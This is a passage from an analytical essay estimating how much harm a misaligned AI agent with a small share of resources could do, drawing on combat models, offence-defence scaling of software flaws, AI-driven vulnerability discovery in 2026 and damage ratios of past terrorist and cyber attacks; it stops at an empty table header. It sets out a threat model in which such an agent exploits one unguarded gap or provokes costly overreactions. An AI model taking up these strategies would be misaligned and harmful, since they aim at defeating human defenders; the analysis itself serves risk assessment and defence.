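Under the linear law, each unit of the agent's forces destroys one unit of the majority's, so the damage it does is exactly proportional to its share, whereas under the square law an agent with a 1% share destroys almost nothing.

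Under the square law, a side also gains by staying together. Airminded's *the air strategist as business guru* (2006) compares an army of 500 with two separate armies of 250. In hand-to-hand combat the sides are evenly matched, but in fighting at a distance the single army can comfortably defeat the other two. By Lanchester's formula, it would have 433 soldiers left after the first battle and 354 after the second.

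A misaligned agent could benefit if the majority fails to combine. Suppose an agent with one unit fights the other 99 units one at a time. Each battle uses up the same amount of the agent's strength, so its unit must be 99 times as effective as each of theirs to draw with all of them in turn. If the 99 units fought together, it would have to be 9,801 times as effective.

Real battles give these laws mixed support. The best-known success is Iwo Jima, where American and Japanese forces fought for 36 days in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a 2022 analysis in which the square law fitted the record with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The linear law also fitted well, at 0.90, so the battle doesn't distinguish sharply between the two. Daily casualty figures from Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, fit neither law.

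There is also evidence that large attacking forces suffer more casualties in winning than Lanchester's equations imply. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites an analysis of historical land battles in which attackers' casualties are proportional to the ratio of attackers to defenders raised to the power 0.685. By this formula, an attacker with three times the defender's numbers suffers about twice the casualties of one with equal numbers, whereas Lanchester's equations imply that the larger force should suffer fewer. The 9,801 therefore applies to an idealised gun battle and shouldn't be treated as an estimate for real conflicts.

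### The paradox of power

The discussion so far has assumed that the majority puts all its resources into the fight. Normally people spend most of their resources on other things, and a small agent can take advantage of that. Hirshleifer published a model of this situation in 1991, and *The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022) sets it out in full. Two sides each divide their resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and a ratio-form contest determines each side's share. Each side chooses the amount of fighting that leaves it with the most, given what the other side does.

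In the simplest version, m = 1 and each unit of productive effort yields one unit of output. If the two sides have 100 units of resources in total, and one puts F into fighting while the other puts in G, they produce 100 − F − G, and the first side receives a fraction F/(F + G) of that output. The first side does best when (F + G)² = 100G, and the second when (F + G)² = 100F. Both conditions can hold only if F and G are equal, so each side puts 25 units into fighting.

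Each side then ends up with half of the remaining 50 units, as long as it started with at least 25. A side that starts with 75 finishes with 25, the same as an opponent that started with 25. The richer side has the resources to fight harder, but it would lose more in production than it won from the extra fighting. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power, because the poorer side gains relative to the richer one.

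A side with less than a quarter of all resources can't put 25 units into fighting, so it puts in everything it has. If it holds a fraction r of all resources, the other side's best response brings total fighting to a fraction √r of all resources, and the smaller side receives a fraction √r of what is left.

The following figures, including the 1% case, are new calculations from these equations, not results Hirshleifer reported. They assume that all output can be seized.

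| Smaller side's resources | Spent on fighting by both sides | Smaller side ends with | Majority ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 94 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 81 |
| 10 | 32 | 22 | 47 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

An agent with one unit spends it on fighting, and the majority spends nine of its 99 units in response. That leaves 90 units of output, of which the agent takes a tenth, so it finishes with nine units and the majority with 81. If people with acceptable aims had held the agent's unit and used it for production, they and the majority would have had 100 units between them. The loss is therefore 19 units, of which the agent took nine and fighting used up ten, so an agent with 1% of resources has done 19% of the possible harm.

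The agent does so well because it has 10% of the fighting forces, despite having only 1% of the resources. If the majority spent 19 units on fighting instead of nine, the agent's take would fall from nine units to four, but the majority would finish with 76 units instead of 81. This reasoning covers only one round. If a larger effort could remove the agent permanently, the majority might well accept a one-time loss of five units to keep far more in every later round.

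How much the agent gains depends on m. In the next table, the agent again has one of the 100 units, and the majority chooses its best response.

| m | Majority spends on fighting | Agent ends with | Majority ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 20.9 | 67.6 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 90.5 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 94.9 |

When m is 2, an agent with 1% of the fighting forces would win only 0.01% of the prize. But here it gets 2.8 units, because the majority commits so little to the fight that the agent has 15% of the forces. When m is 4, the agent ends up with less than it started with, although the majority still loses about four units to the fighting.

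Harm is concave in share in this model, but splitting the agent into many smaller ones doesn't increase it. When m = 1, a hundred independent agents with 0.01 units each still take nine units in total. They all fight over the same output, so the majority responds to their combined strength and needs only nine units of its own to do so.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all output can be seized. If a hundred equal agents all played this game against one another, each would put 99% of its resources into fighting, and together they would produce only one unit. Ordinary economies are very different, partly because law and police make most property fairly secure. The figure of nine units is best read as what an agent with 1% of resources could take from people whose only protection is the resources they put into fighting it.

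### The paradox in the laboratory

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. Participants divided their resources between production and conflict over repeated rounds. Some kept the same partner throughout, while others got a new random partner each round. The weaker player was the one who started with fewer resources.

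The main question was whether people would fight as much as the model predicts or cooperate to produce more for everyone. Their behaviour was much closer to the model's prediction, and the results supported the paradox of power. But people fought somewhat less than self-interest alone would suggest, especially when they had the same partner for many rounds, which suggests they were learning to cooperate.

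In a later version of the game, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that repeated play greatly reduced fighting because some groups avoided it altogether, though often only after much conflict at the start. The researchers also found that letting defeated players destroy resources could reduce fighting in games without repetition.

These experiments show that people respond to the incentives in Hirshleifer's model roughly as he expected. But the researchers chose what each side could seize, so the results can't establish that real conflicts have those incentives. The tendency to make peace reduces waste only when both sides want peace, and an agent that gains nothing from peaceful exchange has less reason to learn to cooperate.

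### Wars that the weaker side won

Historically, strength might seem to matter less than any of these models suggest. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined 197 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them. In a later book with the same title, he put the figure at 28.5% for about 200 wars and found that it rose steeply over time.

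| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

"Much stronger" has an unusual meaning here. Arreguín-Toft measured a country's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, since great powers have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if the ratio was still at least five to one, or ten to one before halving. A side with 3.2 times the soldiers and 3.2 times the people meets that threshold, so the weaker side could have almost a quarter of the two countries' combined soldiers, far more than 1%.

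If every weaker side had as many soldiers as the limit allows, 1 to the enemy's 3.2, the ratio form with m = 1 gives it a 24% chance of winning. A success rate of 28.5% corresponds to an m of about 0.8, at which an agent with 1% of forces would win about 2.5% of the time. Many of the wars were more unequal than 1 to 3.2, which would mean a lower m and a better chance for the small agent.

This estimate probably overstates the weaker side's chances, for two reasons. Countries with no hope of success often give in without a war, so weak countries with some advantage are overrepresented among those that fought. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, including the Korean War, in which neither side conquered the other.

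He attributes the results mainly to strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do by avoiding battle and inflicting losses. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when they used opposite approaches. Wars of opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years rather than 2.7, and he argues that delay defeats strong countries because their leaders and people expect a quick victory.

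His main example is the Vietnam War. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million soldiers, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 soldiers. By his measure, after halving the American figure and counting allies, the American side was 53 times as powerful, although the United States had only about ten times as many soldiers. He judges that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969. But the war continued, the American public turned against it, and the United States withdrew in 1973.

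North Vietnam succeeded because the United States withdrew. It later took over South Vietnam, but it had no prospect of governing the United States. Weaker countries sometimes win on the battlefield, as Japan did against China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, but Japan didn't come to rule either country as a whole. In these data, a war counts as a victory for the weak side if the strong side fails to get what it wanted. The equivalent for a misaligned agent with 1% of resources would be keeping its 1%, which displaces exactly as much as the proportionality assumption predicts.

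The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that large countries lose small wars because their own survival isn't at stake, while the small country's is. If he was right, people would fight an agent that threatened everyone much harder than large countries fought those wars, so the record of past wars would overstate the agent's chances. Arreguín-Toft disagrees that power determines resolve this way, because American leaders thought a great deal was at stake in Vietnam. But he accepts that public pressure forced the American withdrawal.

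His account of guerrilla war also suggests that many misaligned agents would struggle to copy it. Guerrillas need a safe place to hide and a population willing to give them food, information and recruits. They also depend on the enemy's restraint. When Russia fought the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus between 1830 and 1859, its columns could not defeat fighters who disappeared into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down the forests, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds.

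## Attack and defence when one gap is enough

Most defenders can't remove every weak point the way the Russians could by cutting down the forests. A border, a city or a computer system has many places where an attacker might get in, and a defender who covers nearly all of them can still lose through one left open. So a misaligned agent with 1% of resources might succeed far more than 1% of the time.

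### The flaws that defenders miss

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how the outcome of a conflict changes when both sides invest more in it. One of their cases is a race to find software flaws that let outsiders do things the program's makers never intended.

Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds D and repairs them all. The attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed, known as zero days. If the two sides search independently, the defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of the attacker's finds, on average, so the attacker can expect to have

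A(N − D)/N

usable flaws. The model assumes that each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left, and that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. An agent's share here is its share of all the effort that goes into searching.

If a system has 1,000 flaws and an attacker makes 1% of a total effort of 500 units, the attacker finds 5 flaws and the defender finds and repairs 495. The attacker can expect about 2.5 of its 5 flaws to remain usable. If the attacker had made all 500 units of effort, it would have found 500 flaws and nobody would have repaired any. With 1% of the effort, it therefore does about 0.5% of the possible harm, half its share. In general, if every usable flaw does equal damage and the defender repairs D of the N flaws, an attacker with share s does a fraction s(1 − D/N) of the possible harm, which is less than s whenever the defender repairs anything.

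### When one success is enough

Damage often grows in proportion to the number of successful attacks. A thief who breaks into two similar bank accounts steals about twice as much as one who breaks into a single account. But some attacks do nearly all their damage if they succeed once. Someone who steals a dangerous AI system can make more copies of it, and a disease can spread by itself after a single release.

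For such an attack, we need the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw. The defender has found any particular flaw with probability D/N, so it has found all A of the attacker's flaws with a probability of about (D/N)^A. The attacker's chance of success is therefore about

1 − (D/N)^A.

In the next table, the system has 1,000 flaws and the attacker always makes 1% of the total effort. Finding 0.1 flaws means a one in ten chance of finding one.

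| Total effort | Attacker finds | Defender repairs | Usable flaws expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 300 | 3 | 297 | 2.1 | 97% |
| 500 | 5 | 495 | 2.5 | 97% |
| 700 | 7 | 693 | 2.1 | 92% |
| 900 | 9 | 891 | 1.0 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 0.1 | 10% |

The attacker's chance of success rises from 10% to 97% and then falls back to 10%, although its share never changes. Even the 10% in the last row is ten times its share. To lower that chance to 1%, the defender would have to repair 999 of the 1,000 flaws.

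Weakening the attacker helps much more when the defence is nearly complete. If the defender has repaired 495 flaws, cutting the number the attacker finds from ten to five lowers its chance of having a usable flaw only from 99.9% to 97%. If the defender has repaired 990, the same cut lowers that chance from about 10% to 5%. Splitting the attacker makes no difference in either case, because five independent agents that find one flaw each are as likely to have a usable one between them as a single agent that finds five.

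Some attacks need more than one gap, because many systems have several layers of protection. Stuxnet, a cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four different zero days. If an attack needs any four usable flaws, the 97% chance at a total effort of 500 becomes 19%, and the 10% chance at a total effort of 1,000 becomes about two in a million. In the second case, an attacker that found twenty flaws instead of ten, while the defender still found 990, would raise its chance more than twentyfold. Harm is then convex in share, so splitting the attacker reduces the danger unless the separate agents pool what they find.

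### Gaps first, then saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe call the rise and fall in the table offensive-then-defensive scaling. When investment is low, the attacker can find gaps to exploit because each side covers only a few points, and the two sides are unlikely to cover the same ones. When investment is high, the defender covers almost every point, so extra effort by the attacker mostly turns up flaws that the defender has already repaired. The pattern also requires that a fully covered point withstands attack, and that the attack fails overall if it fails at every point.

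The same thing happens in their model of a ground invasion. Suppose a border has 1,000 points, each with room for one unit of force on each side, and an attacker must outnumber the defender by more than two to one at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it does best to spread its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates as much force as it can on a few points.

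An attacker with 1% of all forces can invade a thinly held border but not a densely held one. With one unit against 99, the attacker gets 0.8 units across the border, since it meets only a tenth of a unit of resistance. With three against 297, it gets 1.2 units across. With five against 495, almost nothing gets across, and with six against 594, nothing does.

France's defences in 1940 had a gap of this kind. The Maginot Line, a string of fortifications on the eastern border, didn't cover the border with Belgium, and German forces exploited that. Cost seems to have been a major reason for the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much. The Allies also exploited Germany's uncertainty about where they would land before they invaded Normandy. They ran a long deception campaign that made Germany spread its troops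 over many possible landing sites. If both sides had had much larger forces, Germany could have held all of those sites more comfortably.

In some conflicts, defenders never reach saturation. Suppose an attacker fires missiles at a warship, the ship fires three interceptors at each one, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target. On average, one missile in eight gets through. If the attacker fires 8 missiles and the ship fires 24 interceptors, the ship can expect one hit. If both sides fire ten times as many, it can expect ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the ship could solve this by surrounding itself with a wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would interfere with one another. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover in place and attack several targets in turn.

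### What better tools change

Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort by both sides. In the table, tools that double what each side finds raise the attacker's chance from 90% to 96% if total effort starts at 100, but lower it from 97% to 10% if it starts at 500. Which side gains depends on how much of the system the defender already covers.

This assumes that the defender can close a gap for good, but some gaps have to stay open. A museum can't brick up its entrance, so it posts a guard there. Suppose a site has 1,000 ways in and enough guards to watch 200 of them. An attacker that finds one way in has an 80% chance that nobody is watching it, and an attacker that finds five has a 99.97% chance that at least one is unwatched. Better search tools help the attacker but not the defender, who may already know about all 1,000 and needs cheaper guards to watch more of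 them.

Detecting forgeries depends on what the checker can compare the item with. A wool buyer can test whether a sample is strong and clean, and better tests make it harder to sell bad wool. But an archivist who has only a letter to go on must judge whether it looks genuine. If a forger's tools are good enough to make the letter match real ones in every respect, no examination of it will expose the forgery. A fraudulent email that perfectly imitates a colleague can't be exposed by examination either. The recipient can still ring the colleague to check whether they sent it, instead of judging the email by its appearance.

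Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for software. One is that the two sides search independently. If they use similar tools, they tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. Suppose the attacker has found five flaws, but four are easy ones that the defender is sure to have repaired. With 495 repairs, the attacker's chance of success falls from 97% to about 50%. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, in which case defensive searching achieves little. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result when both sides find only a few flaws, but not when the defender finds most of them.

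The other assumption is that nobody adds new flaws. Suppose the defender has repaired 990 of the 1,000 flaws and a software update then adds 50 more. An attacker who finds ten flaws now has a 44% chance of success instead of 10%. To stay ahead, a defender has to keep repairing flaws faster than programmers create them.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired in 2026

AI has made flaws much easier to find. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws by 13 November 2026, compared with another organisation's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searching with AI.

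Attackers have exploited a steady 1.4% or so of recorded flaws, so a doubling of the total means about twice as many exploited flaws. A narrower count by Google also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. Greig (2026) reported these figures in The Record, based on Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026).

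Most of this increase came from flaws that already had a patch, rather than from new zero days. Google's researchers found that attackers were getting better at exploiting these flaws because many users hadn't installed the patch. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, D should therefore count only the flaws that defenders have patched on the machines people use, since finding or reporting a flaw doesn't by itself make a system harder to attack.

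Project Glasswing shows how large the gap between finding flaws and repairing them can be. Anthropic, an AI company, started the project in April 2026 to let selected organisations search important software for flaws with its Mythos model. It also reports flaws to the people who maintain open-source software, many of whom have little time to spare. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the totals that Anthropic had published by 2 November.

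| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a lower figure of 217 repairs, from an analysis by VulnCheck. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. Even by the higher count, maintainers had repaired only 12% of the flaws reported to them.

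If defenders found 990 of 1,000 flaws and repaired 12% of those, D would be about 120. A single flaw found by an attacker would then have an 88% chance of still being open. If the defenders had repaired all 990, the chance would be 1%.

The 12% figure probably understates progress, because repairs take time to write. In May, maintainers had repaired 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported, or 6%, according to a company statement quoted on Openwall (2026). The repaired fraction has since doubled, although the number of reported flaws awaiting repair has tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The totals also leave out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

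People are the main bottleneck in open-source software. By October, Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000 possible flaws found by then. The company also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, which left the maintainers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. He found that 19 didn't describe real vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity.

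These findings don't seem to have helped attackers much so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 recorded flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and has an interest in how people judge rival sources, but the figure fits a wider pattern. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) cites a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people discover flaws more than exploit them.

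The records also contain some evidence about saturation. In the model, the chance that a flaw found by one searcher is already known to another equals the fraction of all flaws that the other has found. Anthropic's register listed two duplicates in September and over 1,600 in November, about a quarter of the entries that it had not withdrawn. VulnCheck thinks this happened because other people found and fixed the flaws first, and it had earlier noticed cases in which a fix appeared before Anthropic had reported the flaw.

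If all the duplicates were independent discoveries, other searchers would have found roughly a quarter of the flaws in these projects. But some may be repeats from Anthropic's own searches, and everyone finds the easy flaws first, so the true fraction is probably lower. New records also rose from about 5,000 a month in January 2026 to over 10,000 in August, which one wouldn't expect if flaws were running out. Software as a whole is probably still far from saturation.

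### Proving that a flaw isn't there

Defenders can use formal verification to rule out every flaw of one kind at once, instead of finding them one at a time. They write a mathematical proof that a program can't fail in a certain way, and a computer checks the proof. This used to take experts years of work, which made it impractical for most software.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to the technology news site OpenNET (2026), Claude turned existing tests, which check only some inputs, into precise statements of what the code should do, then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory error.

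The proofs cover only one class of error, in the parts of the code that the tests exercised, when compiled for one type of processor. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean many different things by "verified". If an attacker needs only one success, a program made from ten libraries is still open to attack when nine of them have proofs. Proofs are most valuable when they cover all the code that a system's security depends on.

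### Whether good AI can protect against bad AI

Boaz Barak expects defenders to win in cybersecurity. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he traces much of today's insecurity to incentives and labour costs. Companies earn money from new features and often don't bear the cost of security flaws. Hospitals and city governments can't afford staff to install every patch and monitor their networks around the clock. So a majority with 99% of resources may put very little of them into defence.

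Barak thinks AI can change this. If code becomes nearly free to write, companies no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs. His example of nearly bug-free software is TeX, a typesetting program whose author stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since. He also thinks even a small charity could have an AI security team that works around the clock. Such a team would cheaply guard the gaps that a defender has to leave open. It could also install repairs promptly, which would remove the opportunity that attackers exploited most in 2026. Barak grants that attackers may benefit first if they adopt AI sooner.

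He also argues more generally that if intelligence grows with computing power, and good actors have far more computing power than bad ones, the good actors can predict what attackers will do and use strategies that attackers don't know about. He concludes that this could shift many conflicts towards defence, provided the good actors use their advantage wisely. That proviso matters because a 99 to 1 advantage in effort still leaves the attacker with a 97% chance of success in the middle of the earlier table. Such an advantage protects the majority only when the majority has enough total effort to cover nearly all the gaps and repairs the ones it finds.

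Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is much more pessimistic. He argues that powerful AI systems with good aims would often fail to protect the world from a few that were out of control. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust good AI systems enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks only extreme measures might work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building such AI, and he considers them unlikely.

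Project Glasswing gives some support to the point about trust. An AI model found about 38,000 possible flaws, but people wanted to check its work before acting on it, and that took far longer than the search. Stenberg's results show they had good reason to be careful. Machine-checked proofs reduce this problem, because a person can trust a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. But people still have to decide whether it proves the right property.

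The disagreement also depends on how similar the skills for attack and defence are. If defence requires roughly the same skills as attack, people can't protect themselves against a misaligned AI without an aligned AI that is at least as capable. Under the complementary strategy-stealing assumption, the aligned AI needn't be any more capable than its rival. But the tasks can differ a lot. Proving that an operating system is free of certain errors is a different job from finding one way into it, and preventing a pandemic is a different job from starting one. The defender needs less skill than the attacker if a simple defence exists, but otherwise even equal skill may not be enough. In software, however, one AI model can find flaws, repair them and write proofs, so progress in attack tends to bring progress in defence.

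Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance between offence and defence rarely changes, since the fraction of people who die in wars shows no long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths are a poor measure, because wars can be long and bloody when defenders have the advantage. Control of territory may be a better measure, and it has become much more concentrated. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago almost certainly held far less than 1%.

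The same post points out that a temporary advantage can be enough. Some states have conquered or wiped out others, and later improvements in defence didn't help the losers. This is a serious problem if one success is enough, because the attacker may have a 90% or better chance of success for a long time, even if defence eventually wins. States that invent a weapon also soon have to defend themselves against copies of it, but an AI with no living body to protect might not have to.

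The post's last objection is that the worst wars have become deadlier. Judging by eye from a chart of war deaths in recent centuries, its author saw no conflict before 1600 that killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide, but several in each century afterwards. A commenter suggested that wars have become more synchronised, and not necessarily more destructive for the countries that fight them. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's population but hardly affected the world total, while the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

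An essay from The Course Correct questions whether there is a single balance between attack and defence. Attacking a mountainous country to seize half its land might require three times the resources needed to defend it, but trying to seize all of it might require no more than the defence, because the defenders would have to spread out. Improving one defence can also make a different attack more attractive. In the essay's example, a country builds walls to keep out one neighbour's army. Its other neighbour has infectious biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, and the walls remove that fear.

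### Biology

As with software attacks, one successful biological attack may be enough, but the defence is harder to judge. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though he thinks new technology could shift the balance towards defence. Defenders have to make vaccines or protective equipment and get them to billions of people, which takes much longer than sending out a software update.

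Defenders don't need to protect everyone to stop an outbreak. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, fully protecting more than two thirds of the population makes the number of cases fall. Early detection and stay-at-home orders also work after an attack has begun, so one gap isn't always enough for an attack to succeed. Barak is less sure about the balance between attack and defence in biology than in cybersecurity, but he notes that attackers need materials, equipment and a way to avoid detection as well as information, and that biological attacks have been very rare. He expects that limiting what AI models tell people will give governments time, which they should use to build better defences and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

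In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill limited novices in mid-2025, even when they had good information. But AI models have improved a great deal since then, and a trial with novices can't show how much they would help a trained biologist.

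## How much damage small actors have done

Another way to test the proportionality assumption is to compare the damage small groups and individuals have caused with the resources they had. The damage ratio is the damage an actor caused divided by the resources it spent. If nobody knows what the actor spent, the damage is divided by what it gained, such as the ransoms collected by Somali pirates.

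Suppose the world's resources are worth W in total, and the worst possible harm is to destroy them all. An actor with resources r has a share of r/W. If it does damage d, it causes d/W of the possible harm, so its harm divided by its share is d/r, the damage ratio. If harm is proportional to share, this ratio is 1. If the possible harm also includes the loss of lives and other things that don't count as resources, the ratio under proportionality is higher. For example, it is 10 if the total possible harm is ten times W.

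### The attacks of 11 September 2001

Nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a staff study for the 9/11 Commission by Roth, Greenburg and Wille, reports that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. The hijackers spent the money mainly on flight training, travel and living expenses, and sent back about $26,000 in the days before the attack.

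*Measuring the Effects of the September 11 Attack on New York City* (Bram, Orr and Rapaport, 2002) estimates the damage to the city at $33 billion to $36 billion by June 2002. This includes $21.6 billion for property and cleanup, $7.8 billion for the lost future earnings of the dead (about $2.8 million per worker), and $3.6 billion to $6.4 billion for wages that other workers lost. Some of those wages were lost because travellers stayed away from the city, so the direct damage is closer to the sum of the first two items, $29.4 billion. Dividing this by the cost of the plot gives a damage ratio of 59,000 to 74,000, even without counting the Pentagon and the aircraft.

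The ratio is much lower if we count more of al-Qaeda's resources. The 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph* leaves the camps that trained the hijackers out of the cost of the plot, because those camps existed independently of it. Al-Qaeda raised about $30 million a year and gave about $20 million of that to the Taliban, its hosts in Afghanistan. If we divide the direct damage by a full year's income, the ratio is 980. The cost of the plot is the better divisor for an organisation that already has recruits, camps and a safe country to plan in, but a group starting from nothing would need much more than that.

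### Costs that the victims added

The attacks also led to losses far from the buildings the hijackers hit. Rose and Blomberg (2011), in *Total Economic Consequences of Terrorist Attacks*, describe a model in which fear of flying cost the United States about $110 billion in output over nearly two years, more than 80% of all the output lost because of the attacks.

Some responses reduced the damage. Firms around the World Trade Center could have lost $43 billion of output, but 95% of more than 1,100 businesses moved quickly to new premises, and the direct loss was only $12 billion. Rose and Blomberg conclude that "we, rather than the perpetrators, are the major determinant" of what a terrorist attack costs.

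Government spending was far larger. *The U.S. Budgetary Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (Crawford, 2021) estimates that wars, domestic security and related costs came to $8 trillion. The table uses the upper estimate of the plot's cost, $500,000.

| Loss | Amount | Loss per dollar spent on the plot | Loss per dollar of al-Qaeda's yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives and property in New York | $29.4 billion | 59,000 | 980 |
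| Output lost through fear of flying | $110 billion | 220,000 | 3,700 |
| War and security spending | $8 trillion | 16 million | 270,000 |

The figures further down the table are less certain. Economists' estimates of the total lost output range from about $35 billion to $109 billion, except for one study that gave a range of zero to $549 billion, depending on how much of the 2001 recession is attributed to the attacks. The $8 trillion includes the cost of the Iraq War, and Rose and Blomberg take no position on whether that war was mainly a reaction to the attacks.

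All of these losses count as harm if they would not have happened without al-Qaeda. But the last two depended on choices that Americans could have made differently. The attackers may also have wanted a costly response. Terrorists "are trying to trigger an emotional overreaction", the criminologist Gary LaFree said in Maryland Today's *The Science of Terrorism*. If an agent can predict an overreaction, it can plan to cause one, so it is useful to calculate one ratio for direct damage, which the attacker could do alone, and another that includes the response.

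### A student, a militia and a wealthy cult

In May 2000, Onel de Guzman, a student in the Philippines, released a computer worm known as the Love Bug. It spread by email and reached tens of millions of computers within days. He later said he had wanted passwords so that he could use the internet without paying.

De Guzman needed little more than a computer and spare time, which we generously value at $10,000. Commonly cited estimates of the damage range from $5 billion to $15 billion, which would give a damage ratio of 500,000 to 1.5 million. These estimates are poor because they depend on guesses about how many computers the worm reached and how much working time people lost, and they don't separate the damage it did from the cost of switching off email systems as a precaution. But even if the true figure were a hundredth of the lowest estimate, the ratio would be 5,000.

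The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in November 2023. By late 2025 they had attacked more than 100 ships, sunk four and killed at least nine seafarers. They paused the attacks after the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025, but many shipping companies were slow to return.

Nobody outside the Houthi movement knows what it spent on the attacks. If it used 1,000 drones and missiles at an average of $100,000 each, it spent $100 million. If each ship and its cargo was worth $40 million, and each death is counted as $2.8 million, the direct damage was about $185 million. That makes the damage ratio about 2, though different assumptions could easily make it 0.5 or 10.

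Most of the cost came from avoiding attacks. Many companies sent their ships around southern Africa, which added about ten days to a voyage between Asia and Europe. Egypt's president said his country lost about $7 billion in Suez Canal revenue in 2024, and the US Navy had fired nearly $1 billion of munitions by April of that year. Those two figures alone would raise the ratio to 80. However, Egypt's loss overstates the loss to the world, because shipowners who avoided the canal didn't pay its fees.

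Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists. After failing to make effective biological weapons, it used nerve gas in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about 20 people in total. Its chemical weapons programme cost $30 million by a common estimate, or about $1.5 million per death. By comparison, al-Qaeda spent less than $200 for each person it killed on 11 September.

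If we again count each death as $2.8 million, Aum's damage ratio is about 2. Injuries would raise it, but nobody knows by how much. A widely used database lists 5,012 people killed or injured in Tokyo. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) describes that number as erroneously high. Many people who went to hospital were frightened but hadn't been poisoned.

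| Case | Resources spent | Direct damage | Direct damage ratio | Cost of the response | Quality of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
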